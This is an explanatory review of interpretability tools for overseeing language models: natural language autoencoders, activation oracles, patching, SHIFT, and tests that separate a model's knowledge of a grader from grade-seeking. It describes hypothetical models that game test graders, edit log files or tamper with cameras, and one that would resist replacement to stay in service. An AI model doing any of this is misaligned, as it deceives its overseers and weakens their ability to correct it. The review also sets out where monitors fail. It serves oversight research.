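Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, had more success by rewarding accuracy directly. They trained NLAs on Qwen3-8B and, for the final 50 training steps, used another model to reward true claims and penalise false ones. This made the checkable claims substantially more accurate, with little harm to most other abilities. When they applied the same reward throughout training, the texts became vague and full of hedges.

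The researchers also tested whether NLAs give an auditor useful information. In one test, Qwen3-8B had to judge when a book was written, how old a blogger was, or what an essayist's native language was. They gave it either the document or NLA descriptions of four to eight activations from the document. The model did better with the descriptions for almost all of the 32 ways of asking. So the NLA revealed information that the model had picked up while reading but didn't use when asked directly. Claude Opus 4.8 was much more accurate from the documents alone, which leaves less room for this kind of gain with stronger models.

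Another test is closer to the grader problem. The researchers gave the model 30 multiple-choice questions with the right option marked by a black square, followed by one with a wrong option marked. When the model got the last question wrong, they removed the mark to see whether the answer changed, and asked a judge to work out from the NLA text whether the mark had caused the error. Performance on this test didn't improve after the first 100 of 500 training steps. On other tests, the texts became less likely to mention a plausible method for a maths problem or reveal a book's period, even as reconstruction kept improving. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that such information does little to help rebuild an activation, so the verbaliser learns to use its limited space for something else.

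What an NLA reveals also depends on which layer it reads. The standard NLA in this study was trained on activations from layer 24 of 36. For six models with secret words, it revealed the word more reliably when the researchers gave it an activation from an earlier layer. Giving the verbaliser activations from 28 layers at once also helped with these words, and results on the other tests were about the same or better. In an auditing test, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that an NLA trained just before the middle of the network mentioned reward-model bias, while one trained two-thirds of the way through did not. If an overseer reads only one layer and finds no sign of a grader, they may have picked the wrong layer.

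### Activation oracles

An activation oracle lets the overseer ask a direct question, such as "Does the model expect someone to grade this code?" It is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, describe how the activations get in. The oracle's prompt contains placeholder tokens, and at an early layer each placeholder's own activation $r$ becomes

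$$\tilde r = r + s\,\|r\|\,\frac{h}{\|h\|},$$

where $h$ comes from the model under study and $s$ is usually 1. The oracle thus receives the direction of $h$, rescaled to a size it can handle. Its training consists of around a million examples for which researchers already know the right answer, including questions about hidden instructions and about the text surrounding the activation.

An oracle learns from known answers, so it has to generalise when an overseer asks about a hidden motive. The wording of the question can also influence its answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that simple rewording shifted their oracles' scores by up to 10% in either direction. They argue that an unprompted description is stronger evidence than a prompted one. If an NLA mentions Russian while the model is reading English, nothing in the verbaliser's instructions suggested it, whereas an oracle asked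 whether the model thinks the user is Russian could guess. But an NLA may never mention what the overseer wants to know.

Torrielli and colleagues tested whether oracles can indicate when they are right. They used models trained to give hints about a secret word without naming it, and asked four oracles for the word 6,000 times each. When the oracles answered in free text, they were right 22% to 43% of the time. Almost all the wrong answers named none of the 20 possible words. Many were "secret" or "password", often copied from the question.

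The oracles' ratings of their own confidence, on a scale from 0 to 100, were useless. One oracle answered "100" practically every time, and another was on average more confident when it was wrong. Asking the same question 20 times and counting how often the most common answer came up was a much better guide. The best method was to have the oracle score each of the 20 candidate words, which raised accuracy to between 53% and 65%. At least 90% of the more confident half of the answers were right. The oracles evidently had more information than their free answers showed. But scoring requires a list of candidates, so it loses much of the advantage over a probe.

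Bersia and Gaintseva found that training a new oracle on each model that needs an audit can give worse results than using an oracle trained on the original model. In the clearest case, an oracle trained on activations from the original Qwen3-8B named the secret word of a modified copy 94% of the time. Oracles trained on copies with a different secret named it 71% of the time, and oracles trained on copies with the same secret only 35%. Probes could still find the word inside the failing oracles, so the information had reached them but did not appear in their answers. The differences were smaller for copies trained to refuse questions about their secret, which were harder for all the oracles to read.

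The oracle may have learned to ignore the word because it was always present in the training activations and rarely helped to answer the training questions. If so, the failure is worrying for anyone looking for a model's objective, because an oracle would probably also learn to ignore a goal that the model represents all the time. NLAs also learn from the model they describe, but in at least one auditing test they still revealed a planted objective.

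### Whether reconstruction is explanation

Šekrst and Geld's central objection is that a text can be good enough to identify an activation and still be wrong about what the activation does. They imagine an NLA text with two parts. The first attributes the activation to apologetic words such as "sorry", which roughly locates it in the space of activations. The second describes the activation's role: the model is choosing to break bad news gently. If the first part is enough for the reconstructor, deleting the second will not worsen the score. Replacing it with a false account, for example that the model is estimating the reader's social class, will change the score only as far as the new wording shifts the reconstructor's guess. A false account close to the right region therefore does as well on the training loss as a true one.

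Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' deletion test may not answer this. True claims mattered more than false ones, but Šekrst and Geld reply that false claims related to the subject also mattered more than unrelated ones, as we would expect if the reconstructor rewarded closeness rather than truth. The test also covered only claims about the input text, not claims about what the model was doing.

Denamganaï (2026) proves this objection in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*. If the verbaliser swapped "rewarded" and "penalised" in every text, and the reconstructor swapped them back before making its guess, every reconstruction score would stay the same, but a human reader would believe the opposite of the truth. So no reconstruction score can guarantee that a reader will learn the truth. Paraphrasing the text wouldn't necessarily expose the swap either, because the paraphrase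 would keep the false meaning.

Real NLAs probably don't do anything so extreme, but there is evidence that their descriptions can allow good reconstruction without being true. Denamganaï cites an experiment in which an NLA that started from implausible descriptions ended up with nearly the same reconstruction score as a normal one, though judges found about a tenth as many of its claims plausible. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) audits 1,517 claims from a released NLA by reversing them one at a time, and describes a case where the reconstruction depended on the wording of a false claim.

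Denamganaï also measured how much a reader can learn from the NLA text. He took about 95 conversations for each of two models, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-12B, and wrote a true description of each conversation and fluent false versions with one or two facts changed. He scored readers on a scale where 0% is what they would achieve with the wrong evidence and 100% is a perfect ranking. For Qwen, readers of the NLA text scored 58% to 74% at identifying the conversation it came from. But a language model judge reading the NLA text scored only 12% for Qwen and about 25% for Gemma at telling the true description from the false versions. The same judge scored 92% to 100% when it read the conversation itself. Replacing the NLA text with an oracle's answer or the logit lens didn't close this gap.

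These facts were all in the conversation, so no overseer would need an NLA to check them. Denamganaï therefore also tested for something an overseer can't determine from the conversation, whether a hint in the prompt had caused the model's answer. A linear probe found this information in the activation, but the NLA texts never mentioned the hint. Bazzani and Mossing had suggested that their own hint test stopped improving because activations may contain little information about what a model would otherwise have done. The probe's success suggests that in some models the activation does contain this information, but it is lost when the NLA turns the activation into text. However, the probe had an advantage because the researcher had trained it to detect this specific information.

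### How far independent checks answer the objection

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using NLA texts to form hypotheses and testing those by other means, rather than treating a good reconstruction as proof that a description is true. They did this in their case studies. When an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 answered an English message in Russian, the NLA texts referred to Russian long before the reply began. The researchers therefore suspected that some training examples paired a translated question with an untranslated answer, and they found such examples in the data.

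In another case, the model had to use a calculating tool that the researchers had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. The model answered 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The NLA texts suggested that it had relied on an answer it worked out beforehand. The researchers checked this with an attribution graph, which estimates how much each SAE feature contributes to an output. A feature for "ends in 91" was active before the tool ran, and it influenced the answer more than the tool's result did. The researchers also edited NLA texts and used the resulting change in the reconstruction to alter the model's behaviour.

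These checks could have contradicted the particular claims they tested, so they support those claims. Šekrst and Geld accept this, but reply that such checks are available mainly for ordinary behaviour and are missing for the hidden objectives and strategic deception that NLAs are meant to catch. They also argue that even when NLA measures of evaluation awareness change as expected, the activation might represent that the prompt looks artificial, rather than a belief about being tested.

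Šekrst and Geld argue strongly against relying on the reconstruction score, but calling the checks "missing" goes too far. An overseer can't look up a production model's true objective, but can still intervene on the model and see whether it behaves as the description predicts. Šekrst and Geld propose this themselves. They would edit the part of the text that describes an activation's role and see whether the reconstruction changes. If it doesn't, the score gives that part no support. If it does, the difference between the two reconstructions can be used as a direction for steering the model. They also want NLA reports to list claims about an activation's role separately from claims that merely identify it, and to publish the error rate for checkable claims as a minimum estimate of the error rate for the rest.

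Untested NLA texts can still be useful, since Bazzani and Mossing's book and essay tests show that they can carry information the model doesn't output unprompted. But a fluent sentence about a motive should be trusted less than a recurring theme, though current evidence doesn't reliably show how much less. If an NLA repeatedly describes a grader while the model writes its program, the overseer has good reason to look for a grader representation with a probe or the Jacobian lens. If the text adds that the model is trying to please the grader, the overseer can test the prediction that suppressing that representation should change the program.

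## How to show that behaviour depends on a concept

A language model that represents a grader might write exactly the same program without that representation. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) showed that a network can encode information that doesn't help with its task. They trained small networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only pairs of sentences in the past tense. Tense couldn't help with this task because it never varied. Yet probes could distinguish past from present tense in the networks' activations with 78% to 83% accuracy, about as well as in networks trained on mixed tenses.

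Much of this information came from the networks' pretrained word embeddings. In a separate comparison, networks that started with random embeddings scored only 60% to 63%, compared with 50% for guessing. A large language model learns from a vast range of text before it is trained for a particular task, so it presumably contains far more information that it doesn't use for that task.

Probes can also miss information that matters. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examined image networks that count objects. In the last layer, probes could read the count from the activations at the objects' positions, but replacing those activations no longer affected the answer. In the middle layers, replacing the activations at those positions changed the answer, even though probes found little information about the count there. So if a probe for the concept of a grader finds nothing, an overseer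 can't conclude that the model's behaviour doesn't depend on that concept.

### Ablation, patching, steering and attribution

Besides steering, an overseer can intervene by ablation or patching. Ablation removes a concept, usually by setting its strength to zero or to its average. Patching replaces part of an activation with its value on a different input.

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, measure the result as an indirect effect,

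$$\text{IE} = m(x \mid \text{do}(a = a')) - m(x),$$

where $m$ is some measure of the output, $a$ is the part of the network under test, and $a'$ is its value on the other input. Suppose $x$ is "The teacher", the other input is "The teachers", and $m$ is the log probability of "are" minus that of "is". If patching one feature raises $m$ from −3 to −1, its indirect effect is 2, and the odds of "are" against "is" have risen about sevenfold. The feature evidently helps the model choose the verb.

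Running the network again for each of many thousands of features is slow. Attribution estimates all the effects at once from the gradient, which is the rate at which $m$ changes as each feature changes. If $m$ rises by 0.5 per unit of a feature and the patch would add 4 units, the estimate is 2. This needs only two forward passes and one backward pass, but it assumes that the effect is proportional to the change. A feature that does nothing until its strength passes 3 has a gradient of zero at 0, so the estimate would be zero even if a patch to 4 changed the answer. Marks and colleagues found that the estimates were too low in the earliest layers, so they used gradients at ten points between the original and patched values. Attribution is best at picking candidates, which the overseer can then test by intervening.

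Marks and colleagues also tested whether a set of features was enough to produce a behaviour. They fixed everything outside the set at its average value and measured how much of its performance the model kept. When Pythia-70M chose between singular and plural verbs, fewer than 100 items, some of them SAE reconstruction errors, preserved most of its performance, whereas preserving half of it took about 1,500 neurons. The comparison favours the features, because each reconstruction error can hold a great deal of information. Still, removing a few items from the set eliminated the model's ability to do the task.

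Interventions can also show which parts of a probe's direction affect the model's behaviour. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) told the language model Gemma-2-9B to answer true-or-false questions wrongly. They ranked SAE features in two ways: by how closely each matched the direction of a truth probe, and by how strongly small changes in each affected the model's answer. The top 100 features in each ranking shared only 12. Removing features that ranked highly in both changed 13% to 27% of the answers, depending on how many were removed. Removing features that ranked highly only for the probe changed 6%, and removing random features changed 1%.

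Part of this difference arises because the researchers chose the shared features partly for their influence on the answer. The gap also narrowed, to 12.2% against 8.5%, when they ranked features on half of the data and tested them on the other half. Even so, a probe's direction is evidently a poor guide to which features the model uses. The intervention also didn't make the model honest. In a test on 800 statements, it changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only 4 the other way, with no gain in accuracy.

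### When an intervention misleads

Researchers compare interventions with random ones and check that the output still makes sense. In the true-or-false experiment, the model still answered "True" or "False" every time.

A model can still give a sensible answer when an intervention produces an activation that the model would never produce itself. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) discusses this danger, and also notes that networks can contain redundant parts. If a model represents the grader in two places, removing one representation may not change its behaviour, and the overseer could wrongly conclude that the model doesn't use the concept.

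An intervention can also make an unused concept look used. Suppose an activation has two numbers. The first is 1 when a grader is present and 0 otherwise, but nothing later in the network reads it. The second is always 0, but would affect the output if it changed. A researcher takes the activation's component along the diagonal between the two numbers from an input with a grader, and patches it into an input without one. This changes the second input's activation from (0, 0) to (0.5, 0.5). The output changes because the second number changed, but the researcher concludes that the model uses its grader concept. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) cites a demonstration that patching can succeed through such a dormant pathway, though researchers dispute how often this happens in practice.

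A successful edit also doesn't show that a feature is one of the model's own concepts. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs with some components held at or near random values. They then tested whether editing features could change one fact about a thing without changing related facts. The partly random SAEs scored 0.73 and the fully trained ones 0.72. An overseer can therefore trust that such an edit changed the behaviour, but should be more careful about trusting the feature's label.

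### Two classifiers that agree

Interventions are most valuable when ordinary testing can reveal nothing more, as with Marks's two behaviourally identical classifiers. Both give the same output on every input in an ambiguous set, $D_a$, and the overseer has to say which one does the intended task.

Suppose $D_a$ contains biographies of male professors and female nurses, and the task is to identify each person's profession. One classifier uses evidence about the person's work, and the other uses their gender. In the hard version, the overseer has no other task data, though they may use general text. In the relaxed version, they also have unlabelled biographies of female professors and male nurses, so they can see where the classifiers give different predictions but not which prediction is correct. Anyone could identify the profession by reading the biography, but the restriction stands in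 for tasks where no human knows the answer.

Redwood Research's benchmark for detecting measurement tampering uses the relaxed version. It provides a trusted set, where the measurements are known to be accurate, and unlabelled examples, where they may be wrong. Marks would rather see progress on the hard version because he isn't sure that developers will have many examples of the difficult cases.

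An intervention can distinguish the two classifiers even on $D_a$. If the overseer removes all information about gender, the gender classifier should fail on the same biographies it used to get right, while the profession classifier should continue to work. The overseer needs to find the information and recognise that it is about gender, but doesn't need an example on which the original classifiers disagree.

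### How SHIFT works

Marks and colleagues turned this idea into a method called Spurious Human-interpretable Feature Trimming, or SHIFT. They tried it on the gender-biased profession classifier, which they had trained on male professors and female nurses only. It has four steps:

1. Use attribution to find the SAE features that most affect the classifier's accuracy on the ambiguous biographies. There were 67.
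2. Inspect the text that most activates each feature and the words it promotes, and decide whether it is relevant to the task. The researchers judged 55 irrelevant, mostly because they concerned gender.
3. Set the irrelevant features to zero.
4. If necessary, retrain the classifier on the same ambiguous biographies to recover lost accuracy.

They measured the results on a set with equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses. A classifier that ignores gender should predict gender correctly only about 50% of the time on this set. "Worst group" is the classifier's lowest accuracy among the four groups.

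| Classifier | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| After removing 55 features | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| After removal and retraining | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

The researchers' judgement worked at least as well for choosing features as the gender labels in the balanced set. When they used the labels to choose 55 features, accuracy on profession was the same, but accuracy on the worst group was only 62.9%. Individual neurons were almost impossible to interpret, and removing 55 neurons chosen with the labels raised accuracy on profession to only 75.5%.

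One reader questioned whether this was the hard version, since the researchers had interpreted the features using general text, which would include some female professors and male nurses. Marks replied that they could have recognised the features from the ambiguous biographies alone. He thought it a rather crazy hypothesis that a feature that responds to "she" would do so only when "she" is a nurse, though this was possible in principle. He accepted that such hypotheses could be harder to rule out with larger models and subtler behaviour.

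### What later work found about SHIFT

A much simpler method does about as well as SHIFT on this task. *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios* reports that deleting pronouns and gendered titles from the biographies, then training a classifier on an early layer of the same model, gives 93.7% accuracy on profession and 89.2% on the worst group. Much of SHIFT's improvement came from features that respond to individual words. Removing just the ten features immediately after the embedding step raised accuracy on profession to 85.6%.

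SHIFT can reveal a problem no one had thought of, whereas deleting words requires someone to suspect gender in advance. This makes SHIFT more useful to an overseer who doesn't know what a model is optimising for. But SHIFT may have worked here only because removing the features had much the same effect as deleting the words. If so, it could fail wherever deletion does. Separating correctness from sycophancy in a reward model would be a harder test, since no list of words distinguishes them.

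Better dictionaries may help. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) used SAEs specialised for the subject matter and raised accuracy on the worst group from 76.0% to 88.5% before retraining, but after retraining the advantage over ordinary SAEs was only half a percentage point. The experiment also used the balanced labels to choose features, so it measures what the dictionary makes possible rather than what a person would find without those labels.

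*SAEBench* (2025), a set of tests for comparing SAEs, turned SHIFT into an automatic score:

$$S = \frac{A_{\text{abl}} - A_{\text{base}}}{A_{\text{oracle}} - A_{\text{base}}}.$$

The score is the accuracy gained by removing the features, divided by the accuracy gained by training on balanced data instead. In the original experiment, the classifier's accuracy was 61.9% before the features were removed and 88.5% afterwards, while a classifier trained on balanced data reached 93.0%. The score is therefore (88.5 − 61.9)/(93.0 − 61.9), or about 0.86. The benchmark uses a probe for the unwanted concept, rather than a human judge, to pick the features to remove.

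*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) found that this score can fall as an SAE trains. On artificial data with known features, the score was negatively correlated with the SAE's true quality when the test removed many features. Chanin recommends against using it to evaluate SAEs. A high score is therefore poor evidence that an SAE would help an overseer with this kind of problem, though this is a criticism of the benchmark rather than of SHIFT.

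Korznikov and colleagues found evidence that SAEs miss rare concepts. They built artificial activations from 3,200 known features, some much rarer than others. Three of the four SAE designs they tested recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, nearly all of them common ones, and the fourth recovered 43%. A reviewer using SHIFT can inspect only the concepts in the dictionary, so a rare but dangerous concept might never reach the second step.

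### Editing a description of an activation

An overseer can also intervene by editing an NLA's text, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did in two experiments. If $\Delta$ is the difference between the reconstructions from the edited and original texts, they steer the model by changing its activation $h$ to

$$h + \alpha\,\|h\|\,\frac{\Delta}{\|\Delta\|},$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength. Using the difference removes errors that the two reconstructions have in common.

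The researchers tried this on Claude Opus 4.6 as it completed a couplet beginning "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model usually ended the next line with "rabbit", and the NLA text at the line break already mentioned rabbits. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" in that text, and steered the model at the line break only. When the steering was strong enough, "rabbit" disappeared, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The intervention worked about half the time, and some of the other lines were garbled.

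Replacing the activation outright with the edited reconstruction had no effect on Opus 4.6. It worked consistently on an older model, Claude Haiku 3.5, with an NLA trained on the layer where earlier research had located the rhyme plan. Opus 4.6's plan may therefore be mainly in another layer or spread over several words, though an inaccurate reconstruction could also explain the failure.

The rhyme result could also be explained by an edit containing "mouse" making the model more likely to write "mouse". Another experiment avoids this problem. The user asked for an odd number between 0 and 100, but the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even numbers. Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers changed "rewarded" to "penalised" in the NLA text for the final character of the formula, and averaged the directions this produced over five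 descriptions. Steering with this average at that one character made the model give odd numbers more often than steering with a random direction did, and the model still always answered with a number.

This edit didn't directly favour odd numbers, so it is better evidence that the description captured something the model used to make its choice. It doesn't quite show that the model came to believe that even numbers would be penalised. Without the formula, Opus 4.6 always gave an odd number, so an edit that merely made the formula harder to read would have had the same effect. The random direction partly controls for this, since it shows that not every disturbance is as effective. A stronger test would use a task where ignoring the reward and avoiding a penalty lead to different answers. The original behaviour also varied with small details of the prompt, and the researchers couldn't reproduce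 it through Anthropic's public interface.

### Truth and what smart humans believe

SHIFT depends on a person recognising which features are irrelevant, so Marks expects it to fail on the choice between "true" and "true according to smart humans". Both features would be active on the same checkable statements, so the researcher would have as much difficulty telling the features apart as telling the classifiers apart.

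Ablation doesn't help much either, because removing the feature each classifier relies on would damage both classifiers on the same statements. In the relaxed version of the problem, the overseer could find statements on which the features differ, but no one can establish whether those statements are true.

The features might differ in how the network computes and uses them. A feature for what smart humans believe may depend on other features about people, such as their education or common mistakes. It would be a warning sign if the classifier's answer to a physics question changed with a feature for how clever the questioner is, though the same feature could harmlessly affect how a chatbot phrases its answer. Marks therefore wants researchers to interpret features by their connections to other features as well as by the inputs that activate them. This would work only if the concept of truth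 has noticeably different connections from the concept of what smart humans believe. It may not, because a model learns much of what it knows about truth from what people have written.

### Mechanisms that no one can tell apart

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) considers the more pessimistic possibility that there is no efficient way to tell which of two different mechanisms produced a given prediction. For example, an AI system that predicts camera footage might predict a good-looking scene because all is well or because someone has tampered with the cameras.

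ARC's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* illustrates this with a test for prime numbers. The Fermat test picks a random number $a$ smaller than $n$ and checks whether $a^n$ leaves remainder $a$ when divided by $n$. Every prime passes. For example, $2^7 = 128$, which leaves remainder 2 when divided by 7. Most other numbers fail, but a few, called Carmichael numbers, pass for every $a$. The smallest is 561 = 3 × 11 × 17, which passes because its prime factors are all different and each factor minus 1 (2, 10 and 16) divides 560.

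Primes and Carmichael numbers pass the Fermat test for different reasons, but no step in the test shows which reason applies. Someone who knew only this test and searched for a "prime" with some unusual property could find a Carmichael number instead. Similarly, an AI system searching for plans with good predicted footage could choose one that tampers with the cameras, even though nothing in its predictor separately represents tampering. An overseer would then have no tampering concept to find or remove.

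Better tests can tell primes from Carmichael numbers, so this example isn't a true case of indistinguishable mechanisms, and ARC knows of no clear case. But mathematicians had the Fermat test long before they had those better tests, and training might likewise produce a predictor without producing a way to tell its mechanisms apart. The post gives a guess of about 20% for the chance that some precise version of "distinct mechanisms can always be distinguished" is both true and strong enough to rule out undetected tampering.

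If it is false, interpretability can't solve the problem in general, however well researchers understand the network. ARC's alternatives include making sensors so robust that no random action could fool them. A system would then have to search for ways to tamper, and that search might be detectable even if the prediction doesn't reveal the tampering. ARC also considers making tampering harder than doing the task honestly, but is uneasy about relying on physical defences against systems that would otherwise tamper.

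Marks is more hopeful about tampering than about truth. Suppose a classifier is supposed to report whether a diamond is still in a vault, but has learned to report whether the cameras will show one. Its answer should depend on the cameras for every input, while the intended classifier should have much less need to represent them. "Camera" is also far easier to recognise than "true according to smart humans". Marks is predicting what networks will usually contain, so he doesn't refute ARC's argument about what is possible in the worst case. His prediction could fail in practice, because an honest classifier may use camera footage as evidence. The overseer would then have to work out how each classifier uses the footage. Marks considers Redwood's tampering benchmark a good test for the field, and worries that it will be hard to make interpretability tools useful elsewhere if they fail it.

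## How a concept in use differs from a goal

A robot that avoids a cliff and one that seeks it both need to know where the cliff is. A probe would find the concept "cliff" in both, and removing the concept would change how each one moves. The avoider should then go over the edge more often and the seeker less often, so the direction of the change helps tell them apart. But it doesn't show why the avoider keeps away. The avoider may be optimising for staying away from cliffs, or for delivering a parcel, which a fall would prevent. If the recipient lived at the bottom and the robot could survive the drop, a robot optimising only for delivery would jump.

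### From concepts to attitudes

Chalmers (2025) argues in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* that an overseer needs to know how a system's active concepts combine and what attitude the system takes to the combination, and that a list of the concepts shows neither. If "kill" and "humans" are both active, the system may be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". A system might represent a war because it believes one has begun, because it is working out what would follow from one, or because it is trying to start one. Chalmers wants researchers to explain AI systems in terms of propositions (claims that can be true or false) and propositional attitudes (states such as believing or desiring a proposition).

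He doesn't assume that AI systems have minds. A thermostat plausibly represents that the room is at 60 degrees and has the goal of reaching 70. Goals and beliefs in this thin sense can still help predict what a system will do.

His long-term aim is "thought logging", a running record of a system's most important attitudes. His sample log for a chess program has four entries: the goal of winning, a judgement with 80% confidence that moving the queen to f8 will win, the goal of making that move, and the move itself. A fuller log would also record reasons by linking each attitude to the earlier ones that led to it. An overseer could then see that moving the queen to f8 is a goal only as a means of winning.

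No log could list all of a system's attitudes, because a system that believes *p* arguably also believes "*p* or *q*" for every *q*. Chalmers suggests logging only the most significant attitudes, or those active at the time. A log of active attitudes could miss a goal stored in the weights that nothing has yet triggered.

Current methods are a long way from this. Chalmers describes a 2024 experiment that used probes to decode names and countries separately, then matched them to form propositions such as "Greg lives in Italy". But researchers train probes against known facts, and they have no independent facts about a system's goals. Sparse autoencoders don't generally show how the concepts they find combine into propositions. A feature labelled "sycophancy" may also reflect a habit of flattering people rather than a thought about flattery. A model's written reasoning may state goals in full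 sentences, but it is often incomplete or wrong about what produced the answer. NLA texts resemble entries in a thought log, but the training that produces them doesn't check whether they describe the right attitude.

There is also a theoretical obstacle, since nobody has a complete account of what gives an internal state its content. Most theories appeal to what causes the state, what the state does, or both. For example, a state that reliably occurs near cliffs carries information about cliffs. Roughly, a system desires whatever its actions would bring about if its beliefs were true. This second principle assumes that the system acts sensibly, and Armstrong and Mindermann showed that observation can't supply that kind of assumption. Chalmers expects the work to take decades, and he accepts that a sophisticated AI system could find ways to evade a thought log.

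### Four readings of "grader"

Suppose a user asks a coding model for a function that converts dates to a standard format. The Jacobian lens shows "grader" throughout the task. The finished function handles every date in the visible test file but fails on many others. The concept could be there for at least four reasons:

- Knowledge: the model has the information that code like this often goes to a grader, but the information doesn't affect what it writes.
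- Prediction: the model estimates what a grader would say, but doesn't use the estimate to choose its code.
- Means: the model selects code that will get a high grade because high grades lead to something else, such as staying in service.
- End: the model selects code that will get a high grade, and it isn't pursuing the grade for the sake of anything further.

If either of the first two is right, the function's failures may be honest mistakes.

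Steering the model along the "grader" direction can't settle this by itself. Šekrst and Geld make a similar point about the experiment in which researchers changed "rewarded" to "penalised" in an NLA text and Claude Opus 4.6 chose different numbers. The edited state evidently affected the choice, but it could have been a belief about the reward, a representation of the task's instructions, or a disposition towards a certain output. Steering would have had the same effect in each case, so the overseer needs tests for which these interpretations predict different results.

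| Readings | What the overseer does | What would separate them |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge or prediction | Adds and removes a feature that the grader is known to reject | A prediction changes with the expected verdict, but general knowledge of graders doesn't |
| Knowledge or means | Suppresses "grader" while the model writes | The model stops tailoring its code to the tests only if it was seeking a high grade |
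| Knowledge or end | Mentions that the grader gives extra marks for long variable names | The names get longer only if the model is seeking a high grade |
| Prediction or means | Steers the model to expect a low grade because a comment is missing | The model adds the comment only if it is seeking a high grade |
| Prediction or end | Offers two finished programs, one that works for the user and one that scores higher | A model that merely predicts grades has no reason to submit the higher-scoring one |
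| Means or end | Convinces the model that nobody will see the grade and nothing will follow from it | The model keeps tailoring its code only if it seeks grades for their own sake |

Each test needs care, because a model that isn't seeking grades could give the same result as one that is. A model optimising only for correct code might revise its code if it expected to fail a test, since a failed test usually means there is a bug. The expected failure should therefore concern something that doesn't affect correctness, such as a missing comment. A model might also use longer variable names because it took the remark about extra marks as an instruction, so the user should ask for short names first. If the task were to write software for marking homework, suppressing "grader" would make any model's work worse.

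Testing whether a model predicts the grader's verdict requires a grader that makes mistakes. Suppose the grader wrongly treats 29 February as an invalid date. If the model's internal estimate follows this mistake, it represents the grader's verdict. If the estimate matches the correct answer instead, it may represent only whether the code is right.

### Means and ends

The value of a means depends on what it leads to. If $r(s')$ is the value that a system places on an outcome $s'$ for its own sake, a state $s$ that matters only as a means has the value

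$$V(s) = \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s)\, r(s').$$

Suppose the coding model cares only about staying in service, which has a value of 1. A high grade gives it a 70% chance of staying and a low grade a 20% chance, so the grades are worth 0.7 and 0.2. If the developers announce that they will instead decide by lottery whether to keep it, both grades are worth the same and the model has no reason to prefer the high one. A model that values grades for their own sake would still prefer the high grade.

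Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, looked for this pattern in what language models say they prefer. They wrote 20 scenarios, each with two starting states, two final states, and known probabilities of moving from each starting state to each final state. They estimated how much each model valued the four states from its choices between them, then checked whether the values fitted a formula of this kind. The fit was better for larger models, and it disappeared when they replaced the realistic probabilities with unrealistic ones. At least in their stated preferences, the larger models therefore seem to rank some states partly by what those states lead to.

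The test is harder to apply to a coding model at work, because a model that learned to seek grades as a means might keep seeking them out of habit after the overseer has removed the reason. The overseer can also try the reverse test, offering the model the further goal if it gives up the grade, but this requires a good guess about what that goal is. Both tests also require the model to believe what the overseer tells it.

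The distinction matters little while the grader is running, because both kinds of model will tailor their code to it. But if the developers decide to replace the model, one that seeks grades in order to stay in service has a reason to resist, while one that seeks them for their own sake may not.

### The grain of a goal

Even if the tests show that the model seeks high grades for their own sake, its goal could be high grades from this particular grader, high grades from any competent grader, or a high number in the log file. A model with the last goal would edit the log if it could.

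Rajcic and Søgaard ask how anyone could distinguish a goal that consists of several conditions from one with the same conditions plus another. They call this the problem of granularity. One of their examples is the difference between trying to win a tennis match and trying to win it within a certain margin.

A well-chosen test can distinguish any two such goals if they ever lead to different actions. For example, a Go program might have to choose between a move with a 99% chance of winning by half a point and one with a 90% chance of winning by 20 points. A program that maximises only its chance of winning should choose the first move, while one that maximises its average winning margin should choose the second, which averages 18 points compared with about half a point for the first (counting losses as zero).

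A system's goal is hard to identify because there are so many candidates. Ten conditions that might or might not be part of the goal give 1,024 possible goals. Examining the system's internals can rule some of these out. For example, if information about the margin never reaches action selection, the goal doesn't include the margin. An overseer also doesn't need to resolve every difference. It matters a lot whether a forged grade would satisfy the coding model's goal, but hardly at all whether the model prefers one competent grader to another.

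### Whether goal-directedness is objective

Rajcic and Søgaard think there is a more basic problem than the long list of candidates. They criticise a 2024 definition under which a system is directed at a goal to the extent that we can predict its behaviour by assuming it is optimising for that goal. Suppose a maze contains a black hole that will swallow the mouse whichever way it turns. Wandering at random is then as good a way to reach the black hole as any other, so whether the mouse counts as seeking it depends on how the researcher chooses to model the situation. If two mice compete for the same cheese, the best move for each depends on what it expects the other to do, and the calculations quickly become impractical.

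Looking inside an AI system probably won't be enough to identify its goal. Different mechanisms can produce the same goal, and part of what defines a goal may lie outside the system. For example, a mouse that has learned to find cheese may represent only "something yellow", just as an astronaut heading for the Evening Star may not know that it is Venus.

In one experiment, researchers trained up to 1,000 simple networks, each on one of two tasks, then trained a classifier to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifier did no better than chance. This is weak evidence against reading goals from activations, because networks can do the same job with very different weights. Running the networks on a few chosen inputs would probably have shown which task each had learned.

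Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a measurement of goal-directedness describes how well a system fits the framework researchers use to study it, not a property of the system. Several descriptions of a system's goals can be equally valid if each predicts well in its own context. Rajcic and Søgaard would rather study how goal-directed behaviour develops in realistic simulations.

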